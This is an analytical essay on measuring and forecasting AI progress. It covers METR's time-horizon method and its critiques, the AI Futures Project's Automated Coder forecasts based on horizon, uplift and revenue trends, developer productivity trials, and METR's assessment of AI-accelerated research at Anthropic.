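METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) checked this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated how hard each task is for AI with item response theory, as the Epoch index does, and let difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve instead of a straight line.

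The curve is close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A 20-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve on task families they had left out of the fitting. It predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era, and some of the curve's estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods nearly agree. So the flat stretch matters more for the history of AI progress than for judging current models.

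Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these ability scores matched the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), better than their own horizons did. METR's straight line seems to have averaged over the flat stretch and recovered something close to general ability on these tasks. That is useful to measure, but it means the minutes on the axis correspond less literally to human time than they appear to.

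Nobody knows what the curve looks like beyond 30 hours. It could flatten again, in which case models would move quickly from one-week to one-month tasks with little gain in ability, or it could steepen. Forecasts of month-long horizons assume that its slope stays the same.

### Where human time predicts little

Nguyen and Fithian offer a checklist for expressing AI ability in units like human time. It applies equally to other labels, such as the price of a job.

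1. Are the tasks representative of the real work that people have in mind?
2. Do a single number for each model's ability and a single number for each task's difficulty describe the results well?
3. Does the label mean the same thing for every task, and have people measured it accurately?
4. Does the label predict which tasks AI will succeed at?
5. Is its relation to difficulty the same all along the scale, so that equal steps can be compared?

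The study assumes that the answer to the first three questions is yes and examines only the last two. On METR's software tasks, the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of AI success overall, and a poor one only in the flat stretch.

On other tasks, human time can fail to predict AI success. In 2025, Kwa and Vincent Cheng tried the method on questions about videos and found little correlation between the two. In April 2026, Matthias Mertens and colleagues reported a weak link between them across a broad range of economically relevant work, using thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks. Kwa also mentions a set of freelance programming jobs that OpenAI assembled. The price of a job should roughly track the hours it takes, but it had no correlation with whether a model succeeded. He says he still doesn't know why.

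METR's formula shows that the horizon becomes almost meaningless when the time a task takes humans only weakly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Suppose a model has a four-hour horizon and then improves slightly, so that it succeeds at 55% of four-hour tasks instead of 50%. If β, which measures how strongly success depends on human time, is 0.7, the new horizon is 5.3 hours. If β is 0.1, the new horizon is about 30 hours. A report that the horizon had grown more than sevenfold would then be correct but very misleading, because the improvement on four-hour tasks is the same in both cases.

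METR's November evaluations included some tasks that nobody can mark automatically, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new tests for AI models, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are hard to put on the same scale as software tasks, because a person may need a week either to design a good test or to write a program, but models are evidently much better at writing the program.

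### Exponential hours, linear ability

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this 426-minute increase would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis uses this comparison in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* to argue that an exponential rise in horizons doesn't imply an exponential rise in ability. Similar comparisons are possible for anything that doubles every six months, since the last seven months always account for more than half of the total.

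Lewis suggests that the exponential may come from people rather than from AI. His rough formula is

human time ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability)

Each extra unit of difficulty then makes a task take ten times as long. Psychologists who study response times commonly use models of this kind. Someone with no training in advanced mathematics might need weeks of study to answer a doctoral exam question that a doctoral student could answer in an hour, yet few people would call the student hundreds of times better at maths. If the formula is right, an AI's horizon will grow exponentially if its ability rises by the same amount each year.

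METR's data and Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores both fit this picture. In METR's data, the share of tasks a model completes is nearly linear in the logarithm of its horizon, and each doubling of the horizon adds about 6 percentage points, or 14 tasks. But there is no better reason to treat either the share of tasks completed or an ability score as the true scale of capability than to treat hours that way, and Lewis would readily agree.

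The obvious reply is that employers buy labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might reasonably count as twice as useful. Lewis grants that this helps a little, but he objects that usefulness also depends on context, reliability and how people adopt the tools, none of which METR's chart includes. He also concedes that our intuitions about ability might be logarithmic, as our sense of brightness roughly is, in which case the exponential could be real. One commenter argued that steady gains on the Epoch index don't conflict with doublings of the time horizon, because they are the same progress in different units. Lewis makes much the same point in his essay.

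A better defence of METR's chart is that its main forecast doesn't need a scale of capability. "Models will complete half of one-month software tasks by 2030" is a claim about tasks and a date, and its truth doesn't depend on how far apart one-week and one-month tasks are in "real" ability. Lewis's argument rules out inferring "AI became twice as capable" from "the horizon doubled". Readers of the chart often make that inference, but Kwa doesn't, and according to another commenter, hardly anyone who works on these measures does.

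### Did progress speed up in 2024?

METR's first paper noted that the doubling time might have shortened in 2024, but the evidence came from only six models. After version 1.1 came out, another LessWrong essay, *METR Time Horizons*, treated the speed-up as confirmed. It estimates that time horizons grew by a factor of about 3 a year before 2024 and 10 a year since. The essay links the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which companies could expand very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for November, which equals a factor of 10 a year, so growth had not slowed by then.

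Lewis thinks the speed-up may come from the tests. METR's suite combines two main collections, and the trend steepens at about the point where models finish the short SWAA tasks and move on to the longer ones in HCAST. A long task is roughly a chain of short steps that all have to go right, so small gains on each step become large ones overall, as they do under all-or-nothing scoring. Steady progress would then look slow on the short tasks and fast on the long ones. Lewis points out that METR's trend was already steeper when its researchers used HCAST alone. He adds that combining two unlike collections would explain Barry's odd result with the easy tasks. He explains the Epoch index's bend in 2024 in a similar way, so he doesn't count it as independent confirmation.

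He calls his own case far from conclusive, because a real speed-up would produce the same evidence. The dispute is about how fast horizons grew before 2024, so Barry's finding that recent horizons change by less than 10% without the SWAA tasks doesn't refute him. Early models could do little except the SWAA tasks, and Kwa says that without those tasks the error bars are extremely wide.

Nguyen and Fithian's curve is a more serious problem for Lewis's explanation. Sharper tests alone don't change the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For horizons to grow faster without faster progress, each doubling of human time has to add less difficulty among long tasks than among short ones. In their curve, doublings add less difficulty only between 2 and 30 minutes, and horizons have kept growing quickly long after passing 30 minutes. This objection isn't decisive either, because their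 model assumes that all tasks separate strong from weak models equally sharply, which Lewis doubts.

The exact rate is also uncertain for other reasons. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, has pointed out that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025 if its estimates for long tasks are systematically too high or too low. The switch to version 1.1 also stretched the scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured with both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of new horizons against old was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Two models whose horizons differed by a factor of 2 on the old version would typically differ by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. This stretch shortens any doubling time by about 17%, and METR's own estimate fell by about a fifth, so version 1.1 is weaker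 confirmation of a speed-up than it seems.

Some of the speed-up is probably real, but perhaps only for tasks like METR's. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, which is true of almost every task in the suite. Kwa notes that AI companies can train on any task of that kind, so it is hard to write one whose results don't overstate how well models do in ordinary work. Faster progress on checkable software tasks would fit both the steep rise on the chart and the poor results on designing evaluations.

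Extrapolations of the time horizon depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in about 27 months if it doubled every seven months, and in about 14 months if it doubled every 3.6 months.

### Connecting horizons to computing power

Costa tried to build a forecast relating horizons to training compute but found too little public data. Of the 62 AI systems in the audit, only seven had both a published estimate of training compute and a METR 50% horizon. With enough data, this approach might let a forecaster avoid choosing between the two slopes, and training compute is more clearly connected to what developers plan to spend.

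All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon, but 19 lacked a compute estimate, including every closed system from 2026. A line fitted to the seven systems with both figures would reflect which companies disclosed their compute, and when, more than how compute affects the horizon. Costa chose the systems for this analysis, so the percentages don't describe all AI models. A fairly simple remedy seems to be for METR or someone else to run the suite on a series of open-weight models.

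Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit were METR time horizons. These share the same tasks, human times and fitting method, so a mistake in any of these could affect all 52 at once, and their agreement with each other doesn't rule that out. Each new version of the task suite also has to be checked for comparability with the previous one. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch between versions would take about 31 models measured on both, but METR re-measured 14.

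## Forecasting the automated coder from three different trends

Many people follow time horizons because they want to know when AI will take over programming at AI companies. From then on, AI could speed up the development of better AI. The AI Futures Project, a small research group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, has been trying to forecast when this will happen. The group has changed both the event it forecasts and the trend it extrapolates.

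### From superhuman coder to Automated Coder

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI automates coding and then develops into superintelligence, all within 2027. Its first milestone was the "superhuman coder", an AI that would be as productive on its own as all of an AI company's coders if each were as good as the company's best one and ran 30 times faster, and there were 30 copies of each. The speed and the copies alone would multiply the amount of coding labour by 900.

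In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) switched to an easier milestone, the Automated Coder (AC). A leading company with an AC would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. More exactly, the AI must do as much coding by itself as today's engineers would without any AI, using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. Because this compares AI alone with humans alone, a company could reach the milestone and still gain a lot from its engineers.

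Nobody will probably run this comparison, because no leading company would give up either its engineers or its AI. Forecasters instead need a measurable quantity that changes on the way to AC, and an estimate of its value when AC arrives. The project has used time horizon, coding uplift and revenue.

### How long a horizon is enough?

The December model extends the trend in METR's time horizon, and the forecaster guesses which horizon an AC would have. The model then allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for AI speeding up its own development.

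It also allows for doublings that get easier. If some future AI can beat people at coding tasks of any length, its horizon must be infinite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. Kokotajlo therefore preferred a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. This put AC in 2029. With an exponential curve and everything else unchanged, he got 2034, or 2030 if the horizon doubled every four months.

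He was even less sure about the horizon that AC requires. He asked whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether AC would need a horizon of 100 years. The second is 1,200 times the first, so reaching it would take just over ten more doublings, or nearly three and a half years at four months per doubling. In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the same growth rate, this moves the forecast date for AC about six months earlier without any change in the measured trend.

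The required horizon also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon on easy-to-verify software tasks is around 20 times longer than on METR's suite. A forecaster who confused the two horizons would be off by more than four doublings.

### What effective compute means

The model plots horizons against "effective compute" rather than directly against time. Effective compute is the amount of training compute a company would need to match a given AI model using today's training methods. If a future AI model takes ten times as much compute as today's best, and better methods make each unit of compute five times as effective, its effective compute is 50 times that of today's best. The forecast uses the horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an AC needs, and projections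 of computing power and research progress to estimate when a company will have it.

But "match" has no meaning without a measure of capability. Suppose a new training method needs a tenth of the compute to reach an old model's maths score, but a third to reach its programming score. The method multiplies effective compute by ten or by three, depending on the test.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this is one reason their website now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by default. In August 2026 they put the best model at 161 on the index and the growth rate at 15 points a year. They assume that the index rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, so effective compute can't be used to test whether equal steps on the index are really equal. They also doubt that one number for training compute still determines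 what a model can do.

### Extrapolating uplift

By August, Kokotajlo and his co-authors had come to give coding uplift the most weight of the three trends. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They preferred it mainly because nobody could say which horizon marks AC, or whether any finite horizon does. Kokotajlo had already said in December that he would rather extrapolate uplift if there were a good study of it every six months. There was still no such regular study, but he and his co-authors thought they could estimate uplift well enough.

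The simple version of their model assumes that (uplift − 1) doubles at regular intervals. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves the gain from AI. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. If U is today's uplift, then

months until AC = 5 × log₂(19/(U − 1))

If today's uplift is 2x, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. Uplift would be 3x after five months, 5x after ten, 9x after fifteen and 17x after twenty, and it would reach 20x in May 2028. Only today's uplift varies in the table.

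| Uplift in August 2026 | Origin of the figure | Months until AC | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | New recruits in METR's second experiment | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2x | Returning developers in that experiment | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | Survey of Anthropic staff | 13 | September 2027 |

Uplift does solve the problem with time horizons. The full model puts uplift at the automated coder at 32x instead of 20x, and using that figure adds less than four months to the forecast. However, the date now depends heavily on today's uplift, which moves it by more than two and a half years across the values in the table. The formula is especially sensitive when uplift is close to 1. Changing today's uplift from 1.04x to 1.08x moves the date by five months, while the same 0.04 difference at 4x moves it by about three days.

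### What the experiments found

The most careful measurements come from METR. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each developer listed tasks in advance, so nobody could look more productive just by writing longer code or splitting a task in two. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

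The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Economists had predicted a 39% saving and machine learning experts 38%. In terms of uplift, the developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they were working 0.84 times as fast.

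These developers knew their large projects, which had strict standards, extremely well and were using the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the slowdown, and it would be a poor estimate of how AI tools affect the speed of staff at an AI company in 2026. The developers also misjudged their own speed, which is more worrying for forecasters because most later evidence on uplift comes from people estimating their own speed.

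METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These savings give the 1.2x and 1.04x in the table.

METR considers its own results unreliable. Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

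All this probably makes the measured saving too small, because the missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts for the missing tasks and developers using assumptions chosen to favour AI, and estimates a 20% speed-up. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. That seems reasonable for AI companies in August 2026, but it depends on a judgement about who was missing from the experiment, since the experiment's own interval includes a slowdown.

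METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to work without AI. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks from the experiment, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

### What staff at AI companies report

In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain over 1x therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen the doubling time to three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly because researchers he respects think uplift is growing more slowly.

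The forecasters accept that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that this affects the growth rate only if the bias is itself growing. That is true if the bias is proportional. If the real gain is always a third of the reported one, for example, uplift rose from 1.08x to 2x, and the gain's doubling time is the same. But the first figure in the series, 1.25x, is the speedup that developers in Becker's trial believed they were getting when AI was slowing them down. If Anthropic's staff were making the same mistake at the start, there was no gain to double, and the series can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

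"Four times" is also ambiguous, because an employee who says it may mean "I get as much done as four people" rather than "I work four times as fast". In the December model, making every coder ten times faster helps about as much as having 100 times as many coders, because extra people get in each other's way and wait for each other's work. Getting as much done as four people would therefore correspond to working only about twice as fast. Reading the answer that way moves AC from September 2027 to May 2028.

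In later informal polls, in October 2026, Anthropic staff reported even higher speed-ups, of up to 12x, according to *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). If 12x were the true coding uplift, the simple model would put AC only four months away. Tadepalli calculates that even 7x would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models, and he doubts that its researchers would agree.

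OpenAI asked its researchers about a trade of this kind. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3x. This question is closer to the definition of AC than a question about time saved, and people may exaggerate less when answering it. But it compares the best current AI with an older model, so the 1.3x leaves out everything GPT-5.2 already contributed. It would be more useful to the project to ask people how many colleagues they would trade for access to any AI at all.

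### Uplift from the amount of code

Code can be counted without asking anyone how fast they feel. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) uses this to estimate "researcher uplift", the rise in a researcher's whole output, of which code is only a part. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the rest, a standard economic formula gives

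researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This formula assumes that people keep spending half their time on code. Kwa also tried a more general formula, in which code and other work can substitute for each other to varying degrees. With that formula, researcher uplift barely changes, but the coding speed-up behind it changes enormously.

| How well code replaces other work | Share of time now spent coding | Coding speed-up per hour | Researcher uplift |
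|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 17% | 23.3x | 2.75x |
| Moderately | 50% | 8x | 2.83x |
| Very well | 95% | 4.2x | 3.07x |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers soon have all the code they need and move on to other things, so they could produce eight times as much code only by writing it very quickly. If code replaces other work well, they spend nearly all their time writing code, and a smaller speed-up is enough for the same increase.

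Kwa concludes that the amount of code is a better guide to researcher uplift than the coding speed-up, but the simple AC model depends on the coding speed-up. A speed-up of 4.2x would put AC about 13 months away, while 23.3x would mean uplift had already passed the 20x mark. Recording what share of their time Anthropic's staff spend on code would narrow the range a great deal and be much easier than another randomized trial.

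The eightfold figure may be inflated. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the estimate is rough. If AI inflates line counts as much at Anthropic, real code output rose 4.4-fold and researcher uplift is about 2.1x. Researchers may also be writing code they would never have bothered with before, such as a nice display of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5x, but he says others at METR disagree.

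### Revenue as a third trend

The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. Lifland and colleagues extend this relationship and guess how much the company will earn when it first has an automated coder. They plot revenue against capability instead of time, so that a slowdown in building data centres would also delay the forecast revenue.

Revenue has the advantage that companies have to count it anyway. But it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers rather than to do research. A company could also keep its first AC for its own use, and then reaching the milestone would not affect sales.

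The revenue that corresponds to AC is as uncertain as the horizon. The authors expect revenue to grow by a factor of five to seven each year. If it grows by a factor of six, a forecaster who thinks AC requires ten times as much revenue as another forecaster does will predict AC 15 months later.

### Three methods, one set of authors

Kokotajlo was struck that the trends in time horizon, uplift and revenue "independently" gave him basically the same date for the automated coder. He had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they implied. The authors call the agreement "somewhat encouraging", which is about right, because the three methods are much less independent than separate measurements would be.

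Each method includes at least one number the forecaster must guess, and reasonable guesses can move the date by years. Someone who already expects AC around 2028 may find that a one-year horizon, a 2x uplift and a particular revenue all feel about right. The authors acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased in this way. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Eli Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before he set his.

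The methods also share inputs. All three use the same projection of effective compute, so if its growth slowed, all three dates would move later. Anthropic is an important source for both the uplift and the revenue estimates, so an unusually good year for the company would make both too optimistic.

The three authors' overall medians for AC in August were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They had the same model and the same evidence, so the 26 months between the earliest and latest medians must come mostly from judgement. The methods would be better tested if a different person set the parameters for each method, without knowing what the others had chosen.

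### How the forecasts moved

| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

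The dates are medians except in the last row. Since August, the authors have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Their earlier forecasts were unclear about whether they made this assumption.

Newspapers treated the December 2025 change as a long delay. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasts a new date in the early 2030s with 2027. But 2027 was only the forecasters' single most likely year when they published the scenario, and their medians were already later.

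Most of the change also came from better modelling rather than disappointing AI progress. With Lifland's parameters, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the earlier model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that milestone. The old model had ignored that software improvements get harder to find, and it contained a bug. New parameter estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments each added roughly a year.

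New evidence mattered more in April 2026. METR had revised its task suite, recent models had stayed on the faster trend, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four. The August forecast added uplift and revenue, but its dates changed only a little.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of their scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75%. At 75%, AC would arrive in mid-2027, which persuaded Kokotajlo to move his August forecast a month earlier. Uplift was much further behind the scenario than the other measures, partly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's start.

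The large change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. On this reading, the model behind the three methods was badly wrong about the present even though the methods had agreed with each other.

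The November forecast is for a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have a team of the world's best researchers and no AI. Under the project's December definition, such an AI must also be an AC, and it needs "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments. The forecast therefore moved to both a harder milestone and an earlier date.

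| Method used in November | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |
| Trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the extra speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Trend in staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

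The February date comes from a small minority of the model's simulations, because most had not reached 1.7x by November. The date is later if the simulations must also show a speed-up of 1.2x in May, since progress was then accelerating less sharply. Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't firmly establish why the model had been wrong, and until they do, there is little reason to trust the simulations that happened to match. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

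## Measuring whether AI has doubled the pace of AI research

The METR estimate that moved the AI Futures Project's dates in November also matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous AI capabilities. The policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI. That phrase is as loose as "twice as capable", but the policy attaches a number to it.

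Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects overall capabilities progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

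Because the baseline is the fastest earlier rate, recovering from a slow year wouldn't count. The word "expects" means that a forecast is enough for Anthropic to reach the threshold. But "overall capabilities progress" has no unit, and Cotra's paraphrase doesn't specify how long a sustained rate has to last, so two people with the same data could disagree about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

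It is worth watching for acceleration before AI can do research by itself. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and objected that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR also considered Anthropic's staff survey weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that came out after the model's release.

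### From lines of code to better models

People who talk about AI speeding up Anthropic's research may mean any of four quantities:

- **Code written** is the amount of code that staff add to the company's projects.
- **Research labour** is how much work researchers get done, as if they were thinking and typing faster.
- **Research progress** is the rate at which they find better ways to train models.
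- **Model capability** is what the models can do, and the policy is concerned with how fast it improves.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research separates labour from progress. If AI accelerates labour five times, it is as useful to the company as making all its employees run five times faster. Research wouldn't go five times faster, because researchers have to test their ideas in experiments, and these need computing power that AI hasn't supplied. Kwa cites a rough formula of Greenblatt's for the case where computing power is unchanged:

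research speed-up ≈ (labour speed-up)^0.55

By this formula, doubling the pace of research requires a labour speed-up of about 3.5x.

Kwa's estimate of labour starts from the code merged per contributor at Anthropic, which was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, labour rises with the square root of the amount of code merged.

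The last step, from research progress to capability, comes from Cotra. Models improve through better training methods and more training compute, and AI is speeding up only the methods. If each used to contribute half of the improvement and methods now improve 1.8 times as fast, models improve 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.4 times as fast. The table combines all these steps.

| Multiple of the earlier level or pace | Late 2025 | Early 2026 | Spring 2026 |
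|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor | 2.5 | 5.8 | 8 |
| Research labour | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Research progress | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Model capability | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Only the first row is a measurement. The other rows depend on the assumed shares and exponents. They leave out any help AI gives with work other than coding, which would raise their values. They also don't account for improvements getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which would lower the values in the last two rows.

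AI's wordier code may inflate the first row, but Kwa doubts that this explains much of the rise from 2.5 to 8, because AI was probably already writing most of the code when the rise began. An easy check would be to have an AI strip every useless line from samples of human and AI code, then compare how much is left.

Even so, the table helps explain why some statements seem to conflict. In April 2026, Anthropic said in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview that AI's effect on the company's overall pace of progress was "well short of" a doubling. A few months later, Kwa estimated that researchers were getting about 2.5 times as much done. He thinks the two estimates probably differ because they are of different things. Greenblatt's formula converts 2.5x labour into about 1.7x research progress, which is less than a doubling.

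### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR worked in the other direction, starting from the capability of Anthropic's models and then asking how much of the improvement was due to AI.

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work.

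METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It did receive their benchmark scores and the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Those dates let METR put released and unreleased models on one timeline. Outsiders see only release dates, but a model may have been helping Anthropic's researchers for some time before its release.

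METR's main measurement was the slope of AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The table compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
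| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The overall judgement applies to well-specified tasks and draws partly on evidence that METR couldn't publish. Most but not all of the team agreed with it. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and would be wider if it also allowed for the choice of which models to include.

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress and make the 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor check on the 1.9. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

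The unreleased models did help distinguish a lasting increase in pace from a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting increase more plausible, and it raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The distinction matters for forecasts because a single jump gives no reason to expect faster progress next year.

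The baseline is harder to judge. It begins around when Epoch's index began rising faster in 2024, so METR at least didn't compare the past year with the slower years before that. But Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which may exaggerate the speed-up. The policy calls for comparison with the *fastest* sustained rate, so the multiple relevant to the threshold may be lower than 1.9.

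### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

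Lifland and colleagues combine the overall 2x speed-up with this 80% share to attribute a 1.7x speed-up to AI. That falls short if the policy's second condition requires AI to produce the whole doubling. If the condition only requires that progress double and that AI be the main reason, a 2x speed-up with an 80% share is enough. Cotra evidently reads the policy in the second way, because she concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

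Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence" METR had found most informative. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had seen, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but couldn't describe what that evidence showed. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

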